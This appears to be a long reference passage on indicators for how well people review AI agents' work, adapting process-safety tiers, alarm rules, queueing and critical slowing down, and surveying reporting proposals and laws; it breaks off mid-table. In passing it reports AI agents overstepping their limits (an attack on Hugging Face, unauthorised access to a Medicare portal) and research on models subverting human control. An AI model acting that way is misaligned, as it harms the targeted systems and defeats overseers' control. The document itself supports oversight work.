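HSG254 also explains what to do when the leading and lagging indicators disagree. If inspections are on schedule but equipment keeps failing, the inspections are probably ineffective. If inspections are late but nothing fails, the guide suggests that the leading indicator is probably too remote from the control that matters. That second conclusion can be premature. If late inspections doubled the number of failures from one a year to two, the chance of a quarter without failures would drop only from 78% to 61%, so one such quarter is little reason to doubt the indicator.

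### The four tiers of API 754

After Texas City, the CSB and the Baker Panel both recommended better industry-wide measures. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), a US industry association, responded with the first edition of *Recommended Practice 754*. It sets common definitions for process safety indicators and sorts them into four tiers, from major releases down to everyday operating discipline.

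The thresholds below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) that follows the 2016 edition of the standard. API revised the standard in 2021.

| Tier | Definition | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release of material with greater consequences | A fire that costs the company $100,000 or more | Public reporting |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 | Public reporting |
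| 3 | A challenge to a safety system | Liquid rises above a tower's safe level, but none escapes | Internal |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | The share of safety actions that staff complete on time | Internal |

A release can also count in Tier 1 or 2 because of its size, even if nobody is hurt and nothing ignites. Otherwise, luck would influence the figures too much. The definitions exclude accidents that just happen near chemical equipment. A worker's fall from a ladder counts only if a process caused it, for example if the worker was escaping a chemical release.

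Companies can compare their Tier 1 and 2 figures because the definitions are standard. API collects the figures in an annual survey and publishes a summary. Each company defines its own Tier 3 and 4 indicators, according to slides Keim presented for API. This makes sense because an indicator that suits one plant may mean little at another, but as a result outsiders see mostly releases that have already happened, while the earlier warnings stay inside the company. Three trade unions had seats on the committee that drafted the standard but withdrew in August 2009.

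### Does the leading and lagging distinction help?

In *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009), the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins supports the move away from injury rates, pointing out that nobody would judge an airline's flight safety by how often its staff get hurt at work. But he is much less convinced by the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, he found that neither the Baker Panel nor HSG254 used the terms consistently.

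Sources disagree about whether near misses are leading or lagging indicators. HSE treats them as lagging, because a safeguard has already failed. According to the CCPS guide, near misses can supply either kind of indicator, and no clear line separates Tier 3 from Tier 4. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that a near miss is an unwanted outcome, so it should not be treated as leading, and that companies undervalue what they can learn from such outcomes.

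Much of this disagreement goes away if people say which event an indicator is supposed to lead. When a relief valve opens, the controls that should have kept the pressure down have already failed, so the opening is a lagging indicator for those controls. It can also be a leading indicator for an explosion, because it happens before one. Similarly, a defect that auditors find in released code is a lagging indicator of review but may be a leading indicator of harm to customers. A company can use both measures without settling which label is correct, as long as it knows which safeguard each one tests.

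Leading indicators can also be mistaken for predictions. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, warns that leading metrics are "also not predictive of the future". They can show that a safeguard is weak, but not when it will be needed. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, 2016) concludes that nobody has yet found a "silver bullet" indicator.

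### Do small events predict disasters?

The tiers form a triangle, with many minor events at the bottom and a few major ones at the top. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) suggests that if minor events become more frequent, a more serious one might be imminent. This is plausible if minor and major events have the same causes. The inference fails when the bottom of the triangle combines events with different causes.

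Suppose a plant has 100 falls a year, none of which could cause an explosion, and ten tank overfills, each with a 1% chance of causing one. A safety campaign halves the falls, but neglected maintenance triples the overfills.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 100 | 50 |
| Overfills | 10 | 30 |
| All minor events | 110 | 80 |
| Expected explosions a year | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Minor events are down by 27%, but the risk of an explosion has tripled. API's tiers avoid the worst of this problem by leaving out ordinary falls by workers, but process events also differ in how much they indicate about explosion risk. A hundred small steam leaks may be weaker evidence of that risk than one overfilled tower.

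It is unclear how well lower-tier events predict higher-tier ones. Leaks increased before the Texas City explosion, but that one case doesn't show how many refineries had a similar increase and no disaster. Major accidents are also so rare that testing the link properly would take a lot of data. Suppose a company divides 20 plants into two groups of ten by their number of Tier 3 events, and the group with more has twice the true rate of Tier 1 events. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.4 per plant a year, five years of data would give about ten Tier 1 events in one group and 20 in the other. Chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap of that size.

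Differences in reporting also make the test harder. A careful plant may record every high liquid level and therefore have more Tier 3 events than a careless one, so more Tier 3 events could occur alongside fewer disasters. The better reason to track minor events is that each one gives the company a chance to find and repair a weak safeguard, which is worth doing even if the total predicts disasters poorly.

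### Tiers for delegated AI work

The following table is this reference's own adaptation of the four tiers, not an industry standard.

| Tier | Equivalent in delegated AI work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An escaped defect or unauthorised action that did serious harm, or easily could have | An agent's billing code overcharges 5,000 customers |
| 2 | An escaped defect or unauthorised action with limited potential for harm | An agent's report gives one customer a wrong delivery date |
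| 3 | A defect or action that got past one safeguard before another stopped it | A reviewer approves code that would delete payment records, and a final test blocks it |
| 4 | How reliably people carry out oversight, and how well it works when tested | The share of payment changes reviewed, or of seeded errors that reviewers catch |

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would clearly belong in Tier 1. Missed seeded errors belong in Tier 4 because each is a failed test of a safeguard, whereas Tier 3 covers real defects. Another company could reasonably put these misses in Tier 3, as long as it did so every year.

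A company could also pair leading and lagging indicators as HSE does. For code review, the leading indicator might be the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and the lagging indicator might be the number of defects that auditors find when they examine a random sample of approved changes in depth. If reviewers catch most of the seeded errors but auditors still find many defects, the seeded errors are probably easier to catch than the real ones, or the agents are making more errors than before.

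At both the Texas City refinery and OpenAI, someone had to check the records to find the problem. Texas City had years of computer records that would have shown managers how often the tower overfilled. OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing, but took 54 days to discover that one had gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

HSE's method begins with a list of what can go wrong. Refinery engineers can write a fairly good one because they know which materials burn and what happens when a tower overfills. Nobody has a close to complete list for AI agents, so a company can choose sensible indicators for the failures it has thought of and still have none for an important failure it missed. Random deep audits help because auditors can notice a kind of defect that nobody expected.

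The equipment also changes much faster. Texas City's vent stack was of a decades-old design, so startups over five years could be meaningfully compared. An AI company may replace its main model several times a year. If it had two Tier 2 events a month and changed models every four months, it would see about eight events per model, and a rise to 12 with the next model could easily be chance. The company would switch models again before it had enough data to be sure. This is less of a problem for Tier 4 measures, because the reviewers and their procedures usually outlast any one model.

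Safeguards may also be less independent, since AI systems that write, review and monitor code can share blind spots. In the earlier example with four safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, suppose two always fail together. The chance that a fault gets past all four is then one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, since each would still fail 10% of the time. The company would have to check whether the same errors get past several safeguards.

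API can set a threshold for releases because the quantity of material released is a reasonable guide to the harm it could do. Defects in delegated work have no comparable measure, since one wrong character in a payment system can matter more than 1,000 faulty lines in an internal tool. A company could sort defects into tiers by how many people they could affect, how much money was at stake, and whether anyone could undo the damage. But staff would have to make those judgements and might be tempted to put an embarrassing defect in a lower tier.

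The most serious difference is that a large chemical release is usually hard to miss, while a wrong figure in a research result can stay in use for years unnoticed. Refineries miss some releases too, as the unrecorded ones at Texas City show, but their Tier 1 and 2 figures are still likely to be more complete than an AI company's would be. If an AI company doubled its deep audits, it would probably find more Tier 1 and 2 defects even if the quality of its work had not changed, so it would need to publish the number of outputs it audited alongside the number of defects it found.

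## Turning indicators into early warning

Every measure described so far can also change for harmless reasons, so early warning depends on reading several together. Chan and colleagues recommend this for their own metrics. For example, they say it could be a serious concern if a company used AI in more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were rising.

### The pattern of slow failure

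In slow failure, people delegate more work and check it less closely. Routine review finds fewer defects per output, while random deep audits imply that more are getting through. The invented team's year follows this pattern. The table adds made-up figures for the quarters between the two given earlier.

| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 | 8,000 |
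| Review coverage | 90% | 85% | 78% | 70% | 60% |
| Detection probability | 70% | 66% | 61% | 56% | 50% |
| Defects found per 100 outputs | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Defects escaped | 19 | 37 | 64 | 100 | 140 |
| Defects escaped per 100 outputs | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Healthy automation can look the same in most rows, but escaped defects stay level or fall, and reviewers still catch about as many planted errors as before.

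The last row is nearly flat, so 300 deep audits would find about five or six changes with a defect each quarter. The manager has to multiply the audited rate by the number of outputs to see the warning. Six defects in 300 audits imply roughly 7 to 43 escaped defects in the first quarter and 60 to 340 in the last. These ranges are wide but don't overlap, so the total has clearly risen.

The measures are not equally informative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance of slow failure, and that the only alternative is healthy automation. Suppose also that the signs have these probabilities and are otherwise unrelated:

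| Sign | Chance in slow failure | Chance in healthy automation |
|---|---|---|
| People review less closely | 90% | 60% |
| Review finds fewer defects per output | 80% | 80% |
| Audits imply clearly more escaped defects | 60% | 10% |

After seeing the first two signs, the observer should put the chance of slow failure at 27%. The third sign raises it to 69%. Almost all the evidence comes from the audits, but they are slow and expensive. The observer can update the other measures weekly from ordinary records and use them to decide when and where to audit.

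### Overload as a queue

Overloaded reviewers usually leave work waiting before they leave it unread. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from submission to the end of the review is then

mean delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose reviewers can handle 100 changes a week.

| Arrivals per week | Mean delay | Delay in working hours | Changes waiting or under review | Time to clear 10 extra changes |
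|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks | 2 | 4 | 0.5 weeks |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 8 | 19 | 2 weeks |
| 99 | 1 week | 40 | 99 | 10 weeks |

Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by 4% but the delay grows fivefold. Coverage stays at 100% because reviewers still read every change. Above 100 arrivals a week, the queue keeps growing until someone intervenes. At 105, it grows by about five changes a week.

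People may respond to the delay in ways that remove the warning. If reviewers skim, spending half as long on each change, their capacity doubles to 200. With 99 arrivals, the average delay then falls from a week to about 24 minutes, much shorter than it was at 80 arrivals with careful reading. Automatic approval has a similar effect. If the company approves one change in five unread, reviewers have 79 left to read and the delay returns to about two hours. Something like this may have happened at the firm that He and colleagues studied, where the longest delivery times fell after 2025 while fewer changes received a human comment.

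A shorter delay is therefore good news only if coverage and depth have held up. The manager can also calculate a figure that skimming doesn't affect:

review load = (changes submitted × time a careful review takes) / time reviewers have

The invented team's engineers spend 800 hours a quarter on review. At ten minutes per change, reading all 8,000 changes would take 1,333 hours, so the load is 1.67. Any load above 1 means that people must be leaving work unread, rushing it or letting it pile up. The manager has to keep the time for a careful review fixed, because recalculating it from recent reviews would include skimmed ones and make the load look smaller, but the time should go up if changes get longer.

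### Alarm rules

A measure that varies by chance needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to act on. A control chart plots the measure over time and sets limits around its usual average, often at three standard deviations. Suppose the team plants 50 errors a month and reviewers normally miss 30% of them. They miss 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the upper limit is about 24.7, and 25 or more misses in a month trigger an alarm.

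This rule rarely gives a false alarm, but it is slow to detect a moderate decline. If reviewers start to miss 40% of the errors, they will miss 20 in an average month and reach the alarm threshold of 25 only about one month in ten, so the alarm would take about ten months on average.

A cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses that a control chart would ignore one by one. Each month, the team updates a running score:

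new score = old score + errors missed − 17.5, or zero if that is negative

The 17.5 is halfway between the normal 15 misses and the 20 the team wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 8. In this example, reviewers get worse after the first month.

| Month | Errors missed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 21 | 10 (alarm) |

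No month comes close to the control chart's limit of 25, but the CUSUM rule gives an alarm after four months of weaker checking. That delay is about average for a decline of this size, and false alarms should occur less than once a decade.

With a threshold of 4 instead of 8, the average wait would be about two months, but a false alarm would occur roughly every two years. That might be acceptable for one measure. A company that applied the same rule to 20 unrelated measures would get nearly one false alarm a month, and its managers would probably learn to ignore them. Planting more errors each month allows earlier alarms without more false ones.

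### Critical slowing down

Some researchers have looked for a warning sign that works even if nobody knows why a system is failing. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggests that many kinds of systems, from ecosystems to financial markets, may give similar signals before a tipping point, where they suddenly shift to a different state. The best-known signal is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

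A simple model shows what an observer would look for. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and let a be the share of a disturbance that remains after one period:

next x = a × x + new disturbance

If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one period. If a rises to 0.9, it takes between six and seven periods for half to disappear. Disturbances then accumulate, and the variance of x, which is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), roughly quadruples. Successive measurements also become more alike, because the correlation between them (the autocorrelation) equals a. Rising variance and autocorrelation could therefore warn of a tipping point even if nobody understands its cause.

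Indicators have given early warning in some experiments. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

However, the researchers knew they were pushing the lake towards a change. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, set three tests for using the method elsewhere. The system must be able to undergo the right kind of transition, the available data must be good enough to reveal the signal, and the signal must distinguish systems that will collapse from those that won't.

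Honeybee colonies passed the first test in mathematical models but did badly on the others. In simulations, the researchers needed more than four years of data to get a dependable signal, and one year was not enough however often they took measurements. They also analysed temperatures from ten real hives, five of which had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed. For each indicator, they calculated how often it would rank a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, where 50% is no better than chance. Variance scored 32% with daily temperatures and 53% with readings every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 48% and 38%. A fall in the average temperature did best, at 57% and 66%. Ten hives are too few for precise estimates, but these results give no reason to prefer variance or autocorrelation to the simpler indicator.

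Other systems can give no signal or a misleading one. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews models that collapse without slowing down first and others that slow down but never collapse. In one model, the variance of a prey population falls as predators push it towards extinction. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which both variance and autocorrelation fall before a shift, so an observer waiting for them to rise would be reassured as the shift approached.

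Even in systems that do slow down, false alarms can be common. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports a simulation in which an alarm based on variance caught 90% of approaching transitions but had a false-alarm rate of 49%. If the same rates applied and one company in ten were approaching a collapse of oversight, only about 17% of the alarms would be genuine.

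Looking back at known failures can make warning signals seem more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) found that simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance could show the same patterns as systems nearing a tipping point. Anyone who studied only AI companies that had suffered a disaster could make this mistake, so they would also need to know how often the same patterns appeared at companies where nothing went wrong.

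Erosion of oversight probably doesn't meet the conditions for critical slowing down. It may have no tipping point, since the invented team's detection probability falls only a little each quarter. A tipping point could exist if repairing escaped defects leaves engineers less time to review, which lets more defects escape. But nobody has shown that this happens, and people might respond by hiring reviewers or slowing the agents down.

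Rapid change also makes early warning harder. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) found that faster changes in conditions left less warning time in a laboratory system that heating could push into strong oscillations. AI models change so often that a monthly test of reviewers gives only a few results per model, far too few to measure a trend in variance.

The review queue comes closest to meeting the conditions. It has a known limit, produces plenty of data, and recovers more slowly as it fills, as the last column of the queue table shows. A manager could time how long reviewers take to clear the backlog after a burst of work, as long as they don't start skimming to clear it. But the manager can usually calculate the review load directly. As with the bees, the simpler measure seems better, because a load of 0.95 or 0.99 is easier to read as a warning than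 a change in variance.

### Deciding what is too much

The alarm rules detect change, but a company still has to decide how much change is acceptable and what to do about it. Chan and colleagues set no thresholds for their metrics and leave the choice of response for future work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published automation metrics would trigger limits.

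A fixed limit is the easiest kind for outsiders to check. For example, a company could promise that its reviewers will catch at least 60% of all defects. The difficulty is choosing the number. One way is to start from the harm the company is willing to accept:

share of defects to catch = 1 − (acceptable escaped defects / expected defects)

If the hypothetical team accepts 20 escaped defects a quarter, it has to catch 60% of defects when there are 50 and 90% when there are 200. If its minimum detection rate stayed at 60%, 80 defects could escape in the second case. A minimum detection rate therefore becomes more lenient as the number of defects grows, unless the company raises it.

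Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who objected, in a survey about automated AI research, that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. This objection is weaker for red lines for human review, where the harm is easier to describe.

The company can set a limit on the trend without knowing what level is adequate. For example, it might investigate whenever the share of errors that reviewers catch falls by at least ten percentage points in a year. But a fall of nine points a year, from 70% to 61%, 52% and 43%, would never trigger an investigation. Comparing each result with the first year's would reveal this gradual decline. Neither rule would reveal that checking was inadequate from the start, as it would be if reviewers had always missed most errors.

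With either kind of limit, the company can commit to a response in advance. A written rule might require auditors to examine 300 recent changes within a month of a CUSUM alarm. Until the audit is complete, agents could submit only as much work as reviewers can read carefully. The halt after a failed comprehension audit is a stricter rule of this kind. Deciding in advance matters because the people who have to respond will often be under pressure to release something.

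Committing in advance to act on an alarm makes false alarms more harmful, so the response should depend on the strength of the evidence. A sensitive alarm could trigger an audit, which takes some experts' time, and a halt could follow only if the audit confirmed the problem. The company should also publish any exceptions it makes, because otherwise it could formally keep the rule while overriding it every time.

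The response also has to work quickly. The invented team's output doubles about every four months, and the CUSUM rule takes four months on average to detect a moderate decline. If an audit takes another month and training new reviewers takes three, the new reviewers will start about eight months after the decline began, when output will have quadrupled. A cap on the agents' submissions could take effect the day the decline is detected. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be much less time left to intervene by the time the figures look worrying.

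### What no indicator would catch

Indicators based on people's judgement can't reveal errors that none of the evaluators would recognise. Suppose the agents make 200 errors a quarter, including 20 that nobody at the company, not even the auditors, would recognise. The best possible audit would find 180. If the agents still make 200 errors a quarter a year later, but 100 of them are errors nobody would recognise, the best possible audit would find only 100, and the company would report a 44% drop in errors. Reviewers could also keep catching planted errors, because the people who plant them would choose mistakes they recognise.

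Evidence from outside the company's judgement can sometimes expose such errors. A prediction may fail, another laboratory may get a different result, or customers may lose money. Evaluators with different training and methods may also notice what the usual ones miss. All of this evidence comes too late if the first test of the company's judgement is a disaster.

A trend also can't give warning of harm that arrives all at once. Boettiger and colleagues note that a large outside shock or an unlucky chance event inside a system can change it without warning. An agent with access to a payment system could delete the system's records in a few minutes, during a month in which every indicator was normal. Monthly tests of reviewers could not prevent this. The company would have to restrict what the agent can do without approval and keep a copy of the records where the agent can't reach it.

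A small step in automation can also cause sudden change. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems do nearly all of AI research but people still choose its direction, which limits its pace. Automating that last task would barely change a measure of how much work AI does. But research could then speed up dramatically, and the amount of work to check could grow just as fast.

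## Proposals for reporting delegation and review

AI companies can use these indicators privately, but governments and the public can't act on a warning unless they see it. Researchers and AI companies have made several reporting proposals. Most would show how far companies have automated AI research, but few cover how much of the automated work people check.

### Three figures to start with

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend roles for companies, governments and third parties such as non-profit research groups. For oversight, they advise companies to start with metrics on how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems may do without human approval. The table gives their ratings for these three metrics and two others that take more effort.

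| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

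The first rating is odd because Chan and colleagues count this metric among the most feasible starting points. Collecting the data is fairly easy, but a company first has to define what counts as a high-stakes decision and decide how to judge AI's part in it. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to approvals the company already requires, such as the sign-off for a training run. Staff would report whether an AI system generated the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged, and how people oversaw it. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, or might not know that an AI system wrote a colleague's memo.

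To measure how researchers spend their time, software would use their screens to classify their activities, such as writing code, instructing an agent or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. These figures would include time spent checking agents' work, which OpenAI's figures on agents' working time leave out. Staff may reasonably object to having their screens recorded, but the company wouldn't have to record everyone all the time. Suppose researchers spend an average of 15% of their time on review, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Recording 200 researchers for one random day each would usually give the average to within two points, and the company could then delete the individual records.

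A permission list would give the level of review required for each kind of action, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies have to set these permissions anyway, so producing the list would take little extra work. However, managers may grant exceptions freely, and reviewers may approve requests without reading them. The list would therefore show where the company requires review, but not whether people do it properly.

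### Confidential and aggregated reports

Chan and colleagues advise governments to develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals or averages. They suggest confidential reporting for four metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how companies divide their computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Third parties could estimate some figures from public sources, build time-tracking software and design surveys. Chan and colleagues don't set a common reporting schedule.

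An industry average can hide the company that most needs attention. If four companies review 80% of their AI-generated changes and a fifth of the same size reviews 20%, the average is 68%, the same as if all five reviewed 68%. Averaging also does little to keep each company's figure confidential when there are few companies. With only two, each could use its own figure to work out the other's. A government that receives the separate figures can see the outlier, even if it publishes only the average.

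The case for secrecy is stronger for some figures than for others. A breakdown of computing use could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, but learning that the company reviews 70% of its code changes would do little to help them build a better model. Chan and colleagues rate defect figures as sensitive because these could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns. A company may want to keep such problems private, but they are the ones the public most needs to know about.

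### Voluntary or mandatory disclosure

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It suggests tracking the size and sophistication of tasks that companies delegate to AI, partly by measuring how often people review the work or intervene. It marks this indicator as especially valuable, but not as especially feasible to collect now.

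They found that outsiders depend on patchy, voluntary releases, and that companies may choose what to share to support a story that attracts investors. Even accurate figures can mislead if a company chooses them after seeing the results. Suppose it tracks ten measures, none of which shows any underlying change. By chance, about five will look better than last quarter, and the company could publish only those. A fixed list of measures would prevent this because readers would notice a missing figure.

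Toner and colleagues describe one option of giving the government detailed, sensitive information and the public a more general report. Workshop participants broadly supported more transparency but disagreed about how much should be mandatory. Some who had worked in government said companies were willing to share information informally. Strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over these exchanges and keep outdated measures in law. These risks are a good reason to let an agency update the measures, but a weaker argument against any legal duty, because the public learns nothing from informal conversations with officials.

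OpenAI wants governments to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop increasingly capable successors. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that companies publish transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets, and hire independent auditors every year to check that they follow the safety rules. Companies would also share measurements of self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically evaluate the companies.

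A company could meet such a duty by reporting agents' working hours and success rates without saying how much of their work anyone checked. However, OpenAI wants the assessors to look early at companies' internal monitoring and the effectiveness of their safeguards, so a regulator could include human review. OpenAI staff have also asked which other metrics would be useful. The hours researchers spend checking agents' work would be a good addition.

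The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint depends on things that don't yet exist, including metrics for self-improvement and a body of certified assessors. This objection is much weaker for review coverage in software, which companies can already calculate from their pull request records. A reporting rule could start with review coverage while researchers work on the harder measures.

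Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas, including automated R&D, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He also wants a government agency to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Testing a model can show how much research it could automate, but not how carefully its developer checks the model's work.

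### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine records it won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for having evaluators work inside the company, since some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments.

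Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops and access to the company's internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may then describe the kind of information it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's permission to publish.

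OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests of model behaviour. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts.

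OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since employees don't need approval to talk to their colleagues.

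More access won't produce figures on human review unless someone asks for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as well as the model itself, and gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model. METR will assess monitoring at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Monitoring is closely related to human review, but watching what agents do is different from checking the work they produce.

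An evaluator with access to the records could test a company's coverage figure in a few days. Suppose the company says that people review 80% of AI-generated changes. The evaluator samples 300 changes at random and finds a real review for 210 of them, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 75%, so either the company's figure is probably too high or the company uses a looser definition of review.

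The companies still decide much of what evaluators can see and investigate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the limits of its work. This is a useful safeguard because when an evaluator reports no problem with human review, readers need to know whether it looked for one.

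### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively once the Act's rules for such systems take effect. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category will normally include a bank's credit-scoring system but not the invented team's coding agents.

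None of these duties requires anyone to report how often people review or override a system's outputs. Article 14 comes closest to a numerical requirement in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This sets a minimum number of reviewers for each decision, but it doesn't produce a figure that outsiders can track.

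The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published under the code, describes how the company assesses and reduces those risks and protects its models from cyberattack. Neither the Act nor the code sets a standard figure for human review of AI-generated work.

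California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more relevant. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A developer could include review figures in either document but doesn't have to. Toner and colleagues conclude that SB 53 and the EU code do little to make indicators of AI R&D automation visible.

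New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, but no figures on how much AI work people review. OpenAI says in its blueprint that SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 share requirements, and it bases its own list on them. That list covers risk evaluations, transparency reports, audits, incident reports, security, whistleblower protection and penalties, but not review figures. SB 315 therefore probably doesn't require such figures either, although one company's summary is weak evidence of what a law leaves out.

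Proposals during 2026 mostly concerned who should do the checking and which incidents companies should report. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for two California bills that had passed the legislature by September. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors. Lehane also wants companies to notify an organisation promptly if a model breaks into its systems during development or testing. OpenAI's June blueprint had called only for reports of incidents involving deployed models, which could have left out the attack on Hugging Face.

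### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms to report on automated and human content moderation, meaning decisions to remove or restrict what users post. Platforms must explain how they use automation, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and report how many decisions they reversed after complaints. Most platforms report yearly and the largest every six months, while very small firms are exempt. The largest must also state how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what qualifications they have. Independent auditors examine the largest platforms every year.

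An AI company could give similar figures on AI-generated work, its errors and its human reviewers. But error rates are hard to compare unless companies calculate them the same way. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal 2,000 of the removals and win 500, while an audit of 1,000 random removals finds 50 mistakes. The platform could report an error rate of 25% (successful appeals out of all appeals), 0.5% (successful appeals out of all removals) or 5% (mistakes found in the audit).

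| What the platform counts as its error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of all removals | 0.5% |
| Mistakes as a share of audited removals | 5% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 25% |

Each calculation is correct, but only the second estimates how often removals are wrong. None includes harmful posts the system failed to remove.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined about 353 million moderation decisions that eight large social media platforms submitted to a public EU database in its first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X, formerly Twitter. They also found that the database's structure didn't fully suit what the platforms had to report, so the platforms were only partly to blame. Outsiders could discover these inconsistencies because the law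 required two overlapping sets of figures. This is a good reason to require AI companies to publish counts as well as percentages.

The European Commission has since introduced common templates, which platforms had to use for data collected from July 2025. The templates make it easier to put figures from different companies side by side, but the figures still aren't comparable if one company counts only successful appeals and another audits a random sample.

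### A minimal report

The eight measures in the following table would cover the main stages from delegation to discovery of errors. They combine ideas from several proposals and are not an existing standard.

| Measure | Denominator | Method | Frequency | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
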